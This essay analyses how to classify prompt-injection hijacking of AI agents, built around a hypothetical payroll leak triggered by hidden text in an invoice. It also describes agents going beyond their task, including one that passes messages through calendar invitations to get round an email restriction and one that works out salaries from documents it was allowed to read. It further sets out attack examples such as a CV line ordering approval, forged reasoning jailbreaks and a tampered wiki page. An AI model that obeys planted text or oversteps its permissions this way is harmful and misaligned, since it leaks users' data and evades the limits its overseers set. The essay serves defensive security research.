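Researchers at Perplexity, which runs AI agents, and Purdue University cover both cases in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They start from the damage, such as a breach of confidentiality, and then identify where it could come from. One possible source is an "external content provider", which can be anyone who runs a web page or can email the agent's user. They also list sources that involve no adversary, including model errors and bad configuration. On this approach, the invoice and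 pension consultant cases are the same breach with different sources.

Li and colleagues also use history to support the claim that hijacking is nothing new. Computer security has long tried to stop untrusted data from acting as program code, and the problem has returned with each generation of computing platforms. They see agents as the latest and perhaps most severe instance.

Yet they do not think the existing defences are enough. Engineers designed many of them for software that follows fixed steps, and for human users who act slowly and have reason to fear being caught. An agent chooses its own steps and takes them at machine speed. When agents give each other orders, an attacker may also trick one agent into instructing another that has more access. Li and colleagues warn that responsibility is then hard to trace to a single component. The attacker's purpose is just as clear, but it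 may be difficult to say which agent was the confused deputy.

### A deputy that cannot be patched

Vassilev and colleagues write that the flaw behind many attacks on language models resembles the one behind SQL injection. In December 2025 David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called that comparison dangerous. He worries that developers who accept it will expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He says that SQL injection attacks, which researchers first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on unprotected databases. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

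David C proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as capabilities would have fixed Hardy's compiler. David C argues that they cannot fix this flaw in a language model, because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

The main objection to the security version is that an assistant has to interpret the invoice, and what it does next depends on that interpretation. Hardy's compiler only passed on the file name, and any compiler with the same permission would have overwritten the bills. The fake Python library's website, however, fooled only a few of the models that Zscaler tested. The attacker's purpose was the same each time, so the difference must come from the models.

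A security engineer could answer that the same is true of ordinary software. An exploit may work on one version of a web server and fail on the next, and nobody concludes that the older version carried out the break-in. A weakness explains why an attack succeeded, but the person who used the weakness is still the attacker. This seems right about who acted, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do. The owner of the web server can install the newer version, whereas nobody has yet shown that any model resists every injection.

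The security response is to build the rest of the system so that it stays safe even when the model follows planted instructions. David C advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that does not rely on a language model's judgement. He is wary of filters that block known attack phrases and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that developers assume injections are possible when they design a system. A developer might, for instance, use several models with different permissions.

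David C reports a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. This is close in spirit to Hardy's capabilities, because knowing what to ask for no longer gives the right to get it. While reading the invoice, the assistant would have only the privileges of an unknown supplier, so it could not open the payroll file.

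Such a rule would also hinder legitimate work. An assistant limited to a supplier's privileges could not check the invoice against the company's purchase orders, which is the sort of job people want an assistant for. Tymshare had the same problem with its compiler. Hardy recalls that every new restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program, and that the rule eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". David C accepts that the loss will sometimes be too great, and writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

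Under this advice, people other than the attacker do most of the work. An employer who knows that the deputy can be confused, and still gives it the payroll file and an unrestricted email tool, has made a choice that others can fairly question. The stranger can still be called the actor, but naming him settles only part of the question of responsibility.

Limiting a model's tools would not prevent some hijackings. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for an interview. The attack requires no tools and leaks no private data. The harm is in the score, which is the output the recruiter asked for. The candidate is clearly the one who cheated, but knowing that does not help the recruiter, who needs either a model that is harder to fool or the time to read the CVs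 herself.

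## The view that the model has failed

Suppose the finance manager had given her invoices to a human clerk, who found among them a note asking whoever reads it to email the payroll file to an outside address. A competent clerk would show the note to the manager or throw it away. She would not send the file, because she knows that she doesn't take orders from suppliers.

The stranger's plan therefore needed an assistant that lacked the ordinary competence to take instructions only from the right people, and some people would call that the most important fact about the leak. The assistant had one task, from the person it worked for, and it sent her colleagues' bank details to somebody else. It would have failed her in the same way if the note had been a prank or had got into the file by accident, as with the sample command that made a documentation chatbot act like a gerbil. The police will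 want to know who wrote the note, but the employer mainly wants an assistant without this fault.

AI developers themselves compare their models to staff. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a conscientious employee who reports to the user or developer. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, compares Claude to experienced senior professionals whom an employer trusts to use their judgement.

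OpenAI also used to classify hijacking as this view suggests. Its 2025 document divided risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and put planted instructions under misaligned goals. An assistant might pursue the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task, such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", or because a third party misled it, for example with instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI had used the same classification in February 2025. Under it, the invoice case would count as a misaligned goal rather than a harmful instruction from a user.

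### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI gave this view a technical form. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's code can reach everything. Real operating systems give programs different levels of privilege, and they proposed the same for instructions. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs, such as web pages and emails.

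Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the goals of the higher-ranking ones, and the model should follow it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. Even a web page can contain an aligned instruction, such as "click here for the score" when the user has asked for the score. Misaligned instructions either contradict the higher-ranking ones or have nothing to do with them. The model should ignore these, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. The manager had never forbidden the assistant to send the payroll file, but the white text in the invoice is still misaligned because it has nothing to do with the task she set.

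To teach a model about aligned instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They also had a second model plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first model. The first model then learned to give its original answer despite the planted instructions.

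They tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date. Its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 per cent, and its robustness to jailbreaks, which the training had not covered, rose by more than 30 per cent. But it also ignored or refused some harmless requests. The researchers note that a model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would be safe from injection but much worse at following instructions in general.

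*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level version of the hierarchy that also accounts for how serious a violation is. It argues that an instruction from a web page that overrides the platform's safety rules does more damage than a conflict lower down, so training should treat the two differently.

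Wallace and colleagues also write that prompt injections target the applications built on top of models, not the models themselves. This fits the model-failure view less well. The stranger wanted the payroll file, which was in the employer's system, and the model could not have leaked that file without access to it. Even so, the weakness that Wallace and colleagues try to remove through training is in the model.

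### What the developers' rules require

In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI's own fixed rules have the most authority, while tool results, quoted text and images have none. The model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated some of it to them. The manager can delegate authority by telling the assistant to follow the steps on a certain web page.

Attackers can exploit a user's delegation of authority, as in one of OpenAI's examples. A user asks the assistant to follow new security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. Because the user told the assistant to follow the page, the page's normally low authority no longer protects her. OpenAI expects the assistant to notice that an IT department would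 be unlikely to ask for this, and to check with her first.

In another example, the user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to her team. A postscript contains an instruction to search her email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches. The postscript is part of her own message, with no quotation marks, so it would count as her instruction if the assistant judged by source alone. The assistant should write the summary, point out the postscript and not act on it unless she asks again. In both examples the assistant has to judge what its user probably wants, because ranking instructions by source would give the wrong answer.

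Anthropic relies even more on judgement. The writer of an invoice is not one of the three kinds of principal in its constitution, but the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It concedes that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, and that they make most sense where a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to try manipulating it. This seems to apply strongly to injection, since attackers will choose the words most likely to mislead the model's judgement.

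OpenAI revised its rules on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that where following instructions literally would not be enough, models should now understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully meet the new standard.

The revision also changed how risks are classified. The list now consists of third-party manipulation, the model's own failures, and harmful instructions from users or developers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. He accepts separating third parties from users and developers, but would have kept misaligned goals apart from execution errors.

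OpenAI has therefore stopped grouping the invoice case with the deleted desktop files. This weakens the model-failure view as a way of classifying incidents, because OpenAI had used it for at least twenty months before giving it up. But OpenAI's requirements for the model have hardly changed, and an assistant that obeys the white text still breaks its developer's rules.

### Why a trained model still obeys the note

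A clerk who obeys a stranger's note might know that it came from a stranger, or she might mistake it for a note from the manager. Ye and colleagues, who used probes to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, draw the same distinction for models. They argue that the failure is one of perception, in which the model mistakes a stranger's words for those of someone it should trust.

As part of their evidence, the researchers sent models harmful requests along with forged reasoning, which imitated the model's own and concluded that it should help. Some forgeries gave absurd grounds, such as that the user could have help making cocaine because they were wearing a green shirt. These worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for forgeries with plausible grounds. A model that recognised the text as someone else's argument would presumably have rejected the absurd ones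 more often. When the researchers had another model reword the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

Attackers who plant ordinary commands don't have to imitate a style, because they can simply state that the text comes from the user. Ye and colleagues put one command into 212 templates, about a quarter of which made this claim. They then used the probes to rank the templates by how much the command registered as the user's, and every template in the top 5 per cent was one that made the claim.

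The software around the model can also cause the confusion. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to trust privileged roles partly from deliberate training and partly from ordinary conversation data, in which assistants almost always follow the system prompt. If the harness puts a stranger's text under a privileged label, the model gives that text more weight, as it was trained to do. Because the failure is then in the labelling, "the agent has failed" would be more accurate than "the model has failed", and the difference matters to whoever has to repair it.

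Repairing the model can make it less useful to its user. Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained to recognise suspicious uploads, but unable to tell who asked for them, must treat every upload as suspicious. The finance manager's assistant might then refuse to send the payroll file to the company's own accountant. The model would be deciding what to send in her place, which is also a failure to serve its principal.

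### What "rogue action" covers

In March 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, sent the US government body CAISI a filing on the security of AI agents. Frontier Model Forum (2026) lists four main concerns: rogue action, disclosure of sensitive data, attacks on a model's integrity (such as poisoned training data), and unsafe configuration. It describes prompt injection as "a core driver" of the risk of rogue action and as a weakness that nobody has yet solved.

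The Forum defines "rogue" as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour by an agent, although the word suggests an agent with plans of its own. This definition covers both the email to the pension consultant and the one to the stranger. It also seems to cover the departing manager's request, since the assistant's sending the salary file to her private address was harmful and presumably against company policy. The payroll leak therefore involves a rogue action under all three explanations. It also counts as disclosure of sensitive data, which the Forum says injection makes worse.

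A company can use such a list to decide what its agents must never do, whatever the cause. But the security officer already knows what the agent did and cannot learn from the list why it did it. The filing does support the model-failure view in another way. The Frontier Model Forum argues that traditional security can control an agent's tools and surroundings, but the model and its harness bring risks that those methods were not designed for. That is a reason to treat the agent's own behaviour as part of the problem even when an attacker triggered it.

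### Whether hijacking is loss of control

Some might go further and call hijacking a loss of control, and in the everyday sense it is one, because the manager's assistant did something she would have stopped if she could. But people who study risks from advanced AI use the term for something much narrower and more serious.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with advice from a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

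- malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks;
- malfunctions, which include both reliability problems and loss of control;
- systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

The report discusses prompt injection in its section on reliability, in a box explaining that attackers can deliberately make AI systems fail. It defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, and by that definition a hijacked agent has clearly malfunctioned. But the box also refers readers to the section on cyberattacks, which comes under malicious use. The report therefore gives some support to both the model-failure view and the attacker view.

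It gives much less support to the claim about loss of control. The definition requires that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The payroll assistant left the manager's control, but it was carrying out the stranger's instructions, so it was still under someone's control.

His control was limited. He wrote a few lines in advance and may have had no way to change or cancel them once the assistant had read them. Even if nobody was in control for the few seconds that followed, the second condition would not be met, because the manager could close the assistant and her employer could cut off its access to email. The loss of the payroll file is irreversible, but the definition concerns whether people can regain control of the system.

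Bengio and colleagues do allow that an AI system could undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to. That person might be malicious, or might believe that humans should have less control over AI. Others might want to remove an AI system's restrictions because they have become attached to it. The passage does not mention prompt injection, but planted text is one way to give such an instruction.

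Hijacking could lead to loss of control, but an ordinary data leak is not an example of loss of control. If a planted instruction made an agent disable its monitoring and keep copying itself to new machines, the hijacking could become a loss of control if the attacker could no longer stop it either. The email with instructions for each assistant to forward it to all of its user's contacts slightly resembles this case, because after a few rounds the original sender is not directing any of the assistants. An administrator could probably still stop it by blocking the message.

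The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists prompt injection and hijacking under "AI agents in the economy", alongside work on confining agents and monitoring them as they run. Its separate heading on loss of control also covers the oversight of automated AI development. AI developers now use AI systems for major parts of their own safety work, and the priority there is to keep those systems and processes accessible and controllable. An attacker who hijacked an AI system that a developer used to check other systems might well cause a problem under this second heading too.

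### A failure without fault

One objection to the model-failure view is that it blames the party who was deceived. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to transfer money, most people see the clerk as a victim, and focusing on the clerk's failure can draw attention away from the fraudster.

But something can fail without being at fault. If an arsonist covers a smoke alarm and it stays silent during the fire, the alarm has failed, but nobody blames it. Ye and colleagues similarly describe role confusion as a structural failure rather than a decision by the model. If the assistant could not tell the stranger's words from the manager's, it did not choose him over her. So one can hold that the model failed and still blame the stranger, and perhaps also the developer who sold the assistant or the employer who gave it the payroll file.

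This answers the objection, but it also makes the view more modest. It identifies something that needs repair, and no longer says who acted.

The comparison with a human clerk works best when the planted text is as crude as the note about the payroll file. It works less well when a fraudulent invoice looks routine and differs from the real ones only in its bank details, because competent people have paid such invoices too. An assistant that pays one has still failed its user, but it may have done no worse than the clerk would have. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar example from OpenAI's new rules, in which an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must in some circumstances stop because of the bank details.

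## The view that hijacking needs a category of its own

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser as a person would, by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the agent's risks and safeguards, sorted the risks by which of three actors might be "misaligned". The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or a website might be hostile.

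The basic argument for giving hijacking its own category is that a harmful aim can come from three sources: the user, the agent, or the material the agent reads. Each explanation of the payroll leak traces the aim to a different source: the departing manager, the assistant that wrote to the pension consultant, or the white text in the invoice. If the invoice was the source, calling the leak misuse seems to accuse the manager, who only wanted a list, while calling it misbehaviour leaves out the stranger who planted the text. The invoice case fits just as badly into Google DeepMind's scheme, which has no separate category for it.

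OpenAI also tested Operator separately for each kind of risk. It trained the model to refuse harmful tasks, and the model refused 97 per cent of requests for illicit activities in an internal test. To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient, a smaller version of the pension consultant's case. To test injections, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Of these, 23 per cent still worked on the final model, compared with 62 per cent without any safeguards.

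Yet OpenAI opens the passage on injections by calling them "the final category for model mistakes", and it defines a prompt injection as a case where a model mistakenly follows untrusted instructions. The document therefore classifies hijacking under both hostile websites and model errors.

This may just be careless wording, but the safeguards overlap in the same way. Operator asked its user to confirm important actions, and it paused on sensitive sites such as email when the user stopped watching. OpenAI introduced both measures to guard against mistakes, and then noted that they also serve as "speed bumps" for attackers.

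In May 2025 OpenAI gave Operator a newer model and published an addendum to Operator's system card. The addendum listed harmful tasks, prompt injections and mistakes as three separate risks (OpenAI, 2025). Confirmations and the pause on sensitive sites were listed as safeguards against both injections and mistakes. None of the safeguards against injections were listed for harmful tasks, where OpenAI relied on measures such as refusal training and limits on heavy use.

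In the same year, OpenAI's Model Spec put planted instructions under misaligned goals, so the company was using two classifications at once. They probably differed because the documents had different purposes. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, so it treats hijacking as something for the model to avoid. A system card describes what could go wrong with a product, including hostile websites.

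### The same three sources in later work

Researchers who build tests and safeguards for agents have often used the same division, as in OS-Harm, a 2025 set of tests for agents that operate a computer. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the division to train a guard, a second model that monitors an agent and is meant to stop it before it does something harmful. The training required many examples of agents going wrong, which they sorted by "where harmfulness first emerges".

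In user-originated cases, the user has a harmful objective, often disguised as ordinary business. In environment-originated cases, the harmful objective appears in something the agent reads, such as an email, a file or the output of a tool. In agent-originated cases, nobody intends harm, but the agent mishandles a vague or incomplete request. It may widen a narrow task or go ahead without checking who should receive something. The email to the pension consultant would belong here.

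The origin of a risk affected how Xiong and colleagues built each example. They had one model play the agent and another play its tools, so that no real harm could occur. Cases in which the risk came from the environment also needed a component that decided how to plant the harmful content in what the tools returned. Sorting by origin helped the researchers cover all three kinds of risk, but the finished guard does not have to name an origin, and its decision to intervene does not depend on one. It labels the agent's work safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, adds a short reason, and stops the agent only if the label is "unsafe".

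Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, applied a similar division to coding agents that control a robot arm. Their 36 tasks have three kinds of danger:

- A user with a legitimate goal overlooks a hazard, for example by asking the robot to wipe a power strip when the cloth is wet.
- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a prohibited image on a whiteboard.
- A third party plants instructions in something the agent reads. In one task, an email falsely states that a joint of the arm can turn by at most 40 degrees. The agent may then lower the limit in the robot's settings from 320 degrees to 40, which leaves the arm much less able to move.

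Sun and Zhang also describe the third-party attack mathematically. The user gives a harmless instruction I, and the world starts in state s₀. The agent reads harmless content c to which the attacker has added some text δ. The attacker chooses δ to maximise

Pr[g(τ) = 1 | I, s₀, c ⊕ δ],

where τ is everything that then happens, and g(τ) equals 1 if the attacker gets what he wanted. This states precisely how hijacking differs from misuse. A malicious user chooses I, but a hijacker controls only δ. In the payroll case, the departing manager chose the instruction, and the stranger chose the white text. When the assistant wrote to the pension consultant, nobody had chosen either of these to cause harm.

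The experiments give less support to separate categories than the definitions do. Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, which made five settings. The injections led to the harmful result in 82 to 91 per cent of tasks, compared with 50 to 100 per cent for malicious requests and 71 to 100 per cent for overlooked hazards. Sun and Zhang point out that the injection results varied least, but these percentages correspond to nine or ten successes in eleven tasks, a difference of one task. No model refused anything. When the harm did not happen, the agent had tried and failed, for instance because it handled the robot arm badly. The differences therefore reflect how well the models control a robot more than how they respond to different sources of danger.

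### Whether every source has an aim

The argument for three categories sorts cases by the source of the harmful aim, but one of the three usually involves no such aim. Sun and Zhang say they sort their cases by where the harmful intent comes from, yet in the case of the robot with the wet cloth, nobody wants the cloth to touch the power strip. OpenAI's "misaligned" model makes a mistake, and Xiong and colleagues' agent-originated cases need no malice either. If we sort these cases strictly by aim, we get two sources, the user and the outsider, plus some accidents. An agent that pursued a harmful goal of its own would be a third source, but it would have little in common with the robot.

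A defender of the view could instead sort cases by where the agent's departure from its task came from. Mistakes then have a source, the agent itself. But this also changes what counts as hijacking. The documentation chatbot that answered as a gerbil would belong in the same category as the stranger's invoice, although nobody had attacked it. The category would no longer show whether anyone meant harm, which was the main reason for separating the invoice from an ordinary mistake.

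### Which category looks new

People who work on computer security can accept the three sources and still deny that hijacking is the new one. In January 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's filing was one reply. In another, dated 9 March, Anthropic (2026) argued that NIST's existing guidance covered outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one. Anthropic said the guidance had no category for an agent that works properly and has not been compromised but still does harm within its permissions.

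Anthropic gives three examples. A user who wants to delete only one person's emails from the last month tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", and the agent deletes both groups. A second agent, which has no access to email, finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the personnel system, uses budget documents, offer letters and public information to work out what employees earn.

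In the salary example, the agent had permission to read every document it used, so it did not technically breach confidentiality, but employees might be just as upset as if it had opened the payroll file. Anthropic describes such cases as failures in which nothing malfunctioned, since an agent is useful because it finds methods the user did not spell out. Anthropic admits that a definition could not settle in advance which methods are unwanted, because that often depends on context.

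Much of Anthropic's evidence comes from NIST's own documents. The standard definition of a cybersecurity incident refers to events "without lawful authority", but these agents were using access their users had given them. All seven examples in NIST's guide to incident response begin with an attacker. Its draft guide to misuse explicitly excludes accidental harm. A 2024 draft of its profile of generative AI risks mentioned misaligned goals, but NIST dropped the phrase from the final version.

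Anthropic treats prompt injection separately, as one of several attack routes that become more serious when the target can take actions. On this account, the invoice case is a familiar one of an outsider attacking a system, while the email to the pension consultant is a kind of case that has no established name.

Anthropic's list nevertheless matches OpenAI's almost exactly. OpenAI lists a harmful user, a mistaken model and a hostile website, and Anthropic lists a human misuser, an uncompromised agent and an outside attacker. The disagreement over which category is the third one largely reflects which risks AI safety and security had each described before agents arrived. People who come from AI safety already know about misuse and misalignment, so they will see hijacking as the addition, while people who come from security already know about attackers and misuse and will see the agent itself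 as the addition.

OpenAI's third class is still narrower than a category for all outside attacks. It consists of prompt injections, while an outside attacker can also use other methods, such as taking over a tool that the agent relies on. Security specialists may therefore accept the broader category and see no need for one that contains only hijacking.

Anthropic's argument also supports the other side more than Anthropic intends. If NIST's advice on detecting incidents focuses mainly on stolen passwords and unauthorised access, people following it could miss a hijacked assistant too. When the payroll assistant was hijacked, it used the manager's valid account and stayed within its permissions, just as it did when it wrote to the pension consultant. But this time a stranger with no authority was directing it, and a log of its actions may not show that.

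NIST had divided the subject in yet another way. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) named three groups of new risks:

- attacks that use hostile data, either while a model is in training or while it is in use, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection;
- models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately built in;
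- uncompromised models that threaten security anyway, for example because they pursue the wrong objective.

In NIST's request for comments, the invoice case falls under hostile data and the email to the pension consultant falls under uncompromised models. The departing manager's case fits neither group, because the request was about the security of agents and NIST did not want comments on people using them for cyberattacks. NIST had also listed uncompromised models two months before Anthropic said they were missing, so Anthropic's criticism applies to NIST's published guidance, not to the request Anthropic was answering.

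The three-source argument has no clear place for backdoors. Suppose a supplier had trained the payroll assistant to send out salary data whenever a certain phrase appeared in an invoice. The harmful aim would have come from the supplier, who is neither the user nor the person who wrote the invoice. Attributing the aim to the agent would put sabotage by a supplier in the same category as an accidental model error. The alternative is to add a fourth source for the people who make the agent.

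In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among the replies to NIST that agents bring new security threats, and that the established principles still apply but need adapting. This does not show that agents need only the old categories. It would fit either Anthropic's view or a separate category for hijacking.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies created a new category, the "SI control incident", which resembles Anthropic's. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order had told agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the definition requires "uninstructed" action by an agent, and that the agencies count anything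 a prompt injection causes as instructed. The email to the pension consultant might qualify if it was serious enough and broke the employer's rules, but the email to the stranger would not.

### A source is different from an outcome

*AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a guard model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, raises a different objection, to how such lists are built. It argues that existing lists often treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as mutually exclusive. Injection describes where a risk comes from, while unauthorised access describes what happens as a result, so one incident can be both.

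Xiong and colleagues' later list has this problem. They put data exfiltration (sending data to someone not entitled to it) among the environment-originated risks, but only one of the three explanations of the payroll leak involves planted text. Sun and Zhang avoid the confusion by listing kinds of harm, such as physical injury and property damage, separately from their three sources.

Liu and colleagues propose giving every unsafe episode three labels. The source is what introduced the risk, the failure mode is how the agent went wrong, and the harm is the damage in the real world. With 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, there are 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible combinations. The payroll case would look roughly like this:

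| | Departing manager | Pension consultant | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Malicious user instruction | Inherent failure of the agent or model | Indirect prompt injection |
| Failure mode | Use of a harmless tool where it breaches privacy | Action without confirmation | Use of a harmless tool where it breaches privacy |
| Harm | Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy and confidentiality |

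The harm is the same in every column, since the 240 employees lost the same thing whichever explanation is true. Whether the failure modes differ is debatable, because the assistant in the invoice case also acted without confirmation and never asked the manager about the email. Only the source clearly differs across all three columns.

The grid settles much of the dispute between the earlier views. Calling the attacker the actor identifies the source, and saying the model failed identifies the failure mode, so both views can be right about the invoice. It also makes sense for OpenAI's Operator card to file hijacking under two categories, since a hostile website can be the source of a model's mistake. The three-category view still works as a way to divide sources, but it doesn't make hijacking an alternative to model failure or a data breach, because a hijacking can involve both.

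Even as a division of sources, it is less tidy than it first appears. Liu and colleagues have four main groups, because they separate tools from the rest of the environment. One of their tool risks, output that contains hidden instructions, overlaps with indirect prompt injection when an agent opens an invoice through an email tool. The other two dimensions also overlap somewhat, since Liu and colleagues describe unauthorised access as a harm in their introduction but as an agent behaviour when they explain the scheme.

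One of the scheme's own examples shows how hard its labels can be to apply. A user asks an agent to find the most active member of a company's online group and send a congratulatory message. A tool's output contains a hidden command to send data to a phone number. The agent notices the command and decides not to follow it, but later sends screenshots to an unverified number anyway. The scheme labels the source as indirect prompt injection and the harm as a failure to do the job properly, although sending screenshots to a stranger looks at least as much like a breach of confidentiality. The scheme allows only one label per dimension, so it cannot record both harms.

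Liu and colleagues also tested how well models could assign the labels to 250 unsafe episodes. The best versions of their guard chose the right source 82 per cent of the time, the right harm 59 per cent and the right failure mode 32 per cent. This seems to favour classifying incidents by source, but GPT-5.2, the best of the general models without the special training, identified the source only 42 per cent of the time.

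The episodes were also artificial. A program chose a source, a failure mode and a harm independently, and language models then wrote an episode to match. The three dimensions were therefore independent by design, and they may not be in real incidents. Planted commands in such episodes can also be easy to spot, as in the screenshot example, where the hidden text told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

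The payroll company's security officer has only a single log entry, whereas those models could read the whole episode. She can establish the harm from that entry, but she can't identify its source.

An engineer may not need to know the source of an error to make some repairs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that stores notes for later use. The agent may save its own mistaken conclusion, or an attacker may plant a false one in a document it reads, and in both cases it keeps acting on bad information. The engineer could correct the stored note in either case. But if an attacker planted the false conclusion, the document would still be there after the correction, and the agent could read it again.

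## Who acted in clear and mixed cases

The police, the employer and the engineer who repairs the assistant may all ask who acted in the payroll leak, but they need the answer for different purposes. The question combines at least five others:

- Who formed the harmful aim?
- Who knew of it?
- Whose authority did the act use?
- Who carried out the act?
- Who could have prevented it?

| | Departing manager | Pension consultant | Invoice |
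|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | The manager | Nobody | The stranger |
| Knowledge of the aim | The manager | There was no aim to know of | The stranger |
| Authority used | The manager's, for a purpose her employer would have forbidden | The manager's, beyond the task she had set | The manager's, beyond the task she had set |
| Carrying out | The assistant | The assistant | The assistant |
| Prevention | The manager, the employer, the developer | The employer, the developer, and the manager if the assistant had asked her | The stranger, the employer, the developer, and the manager if the assistant had asked her |

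People who hold the competing views could accept nearly all of this table, but they disagree about which row should decide how a hijacking is classified. Those who regard the attacker as the actor go by the harmful aim, while those who apply the confused deputy analysis go by authority. Those who call the leak a model failure go by who carried out the act. In OpenAI's three sources, the classification depends on the harmful aim when somebody had one, and on the agent's behaviour when nobody did. An employer deciding what to change will care most about prevention.

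### Whether the assistant knew

The table's answer most open to dispute is its omission of the assistant from the row on knowledge. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes much like those of Ye and colleagues in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. The probes estimated, just before a model began to reply, whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. In eight models, the best probes ranked a poisoned result above a clean one 93 to 98 per cent of the time, even with attacks and tasks not in their training data.

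Some of these models obeyed the planted text anyway. On a set of difficult tests, 34.6 per cent of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded. The researchers then inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score was high, and the success rate fell to zero.

This does not quite show that the model knew the instruction was planted and obeyed it anyway. A probe can show that activations contain some information, but it is harder to establish what that information is about. For two of the Qwen models, the description that best matched the probe's scores was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A model could detect such a directive and still mistake it for one it should follow, which is the confusion Ye and colleagues described.

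Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* rejects the word "confused". The browser company's researchers got an agent to send them a user's conversation. The agent's reasoning showed it working through the planted steps and reporting its progress. Brave concludes that the agent behaved as designed when it followed instructions in its context window.

Another experiment bears on whether an agent decides anything. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed test episodes up to the point where an agent first read planted text, then let it continue several times from there. With reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen3-8B obeyed the text in some runs but not others in 7 per cent of situations. With reasoning switched on, this rose to 28 per cent. Hardy's compiler had no such variation. But some of the model's variation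 is chance in how it generates text, and it would be odd to call that a choice. Reasoning also made Qwen3 safer but two other models less safe.

### Acting through someone who does not know

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit offences through others. In the 1840 English case of Michael, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's own, so she was guilty of murder.

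The case appears in the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the section of the country's Criminal Code that contains this doctrine. Under the section, a person commits an offence through someone else if he has the guilty mind that the offence requires, he procures (intentionally causes) the other person's conduct, and that conduct would have been an offence if he had done it himself. A passenger who openly plies a driver with alcohol only aids the driver's offence, but one who secretly adds alcohol to the driver's drinks procures it, and the white text in the invoice resembles the secretly added alcohol.

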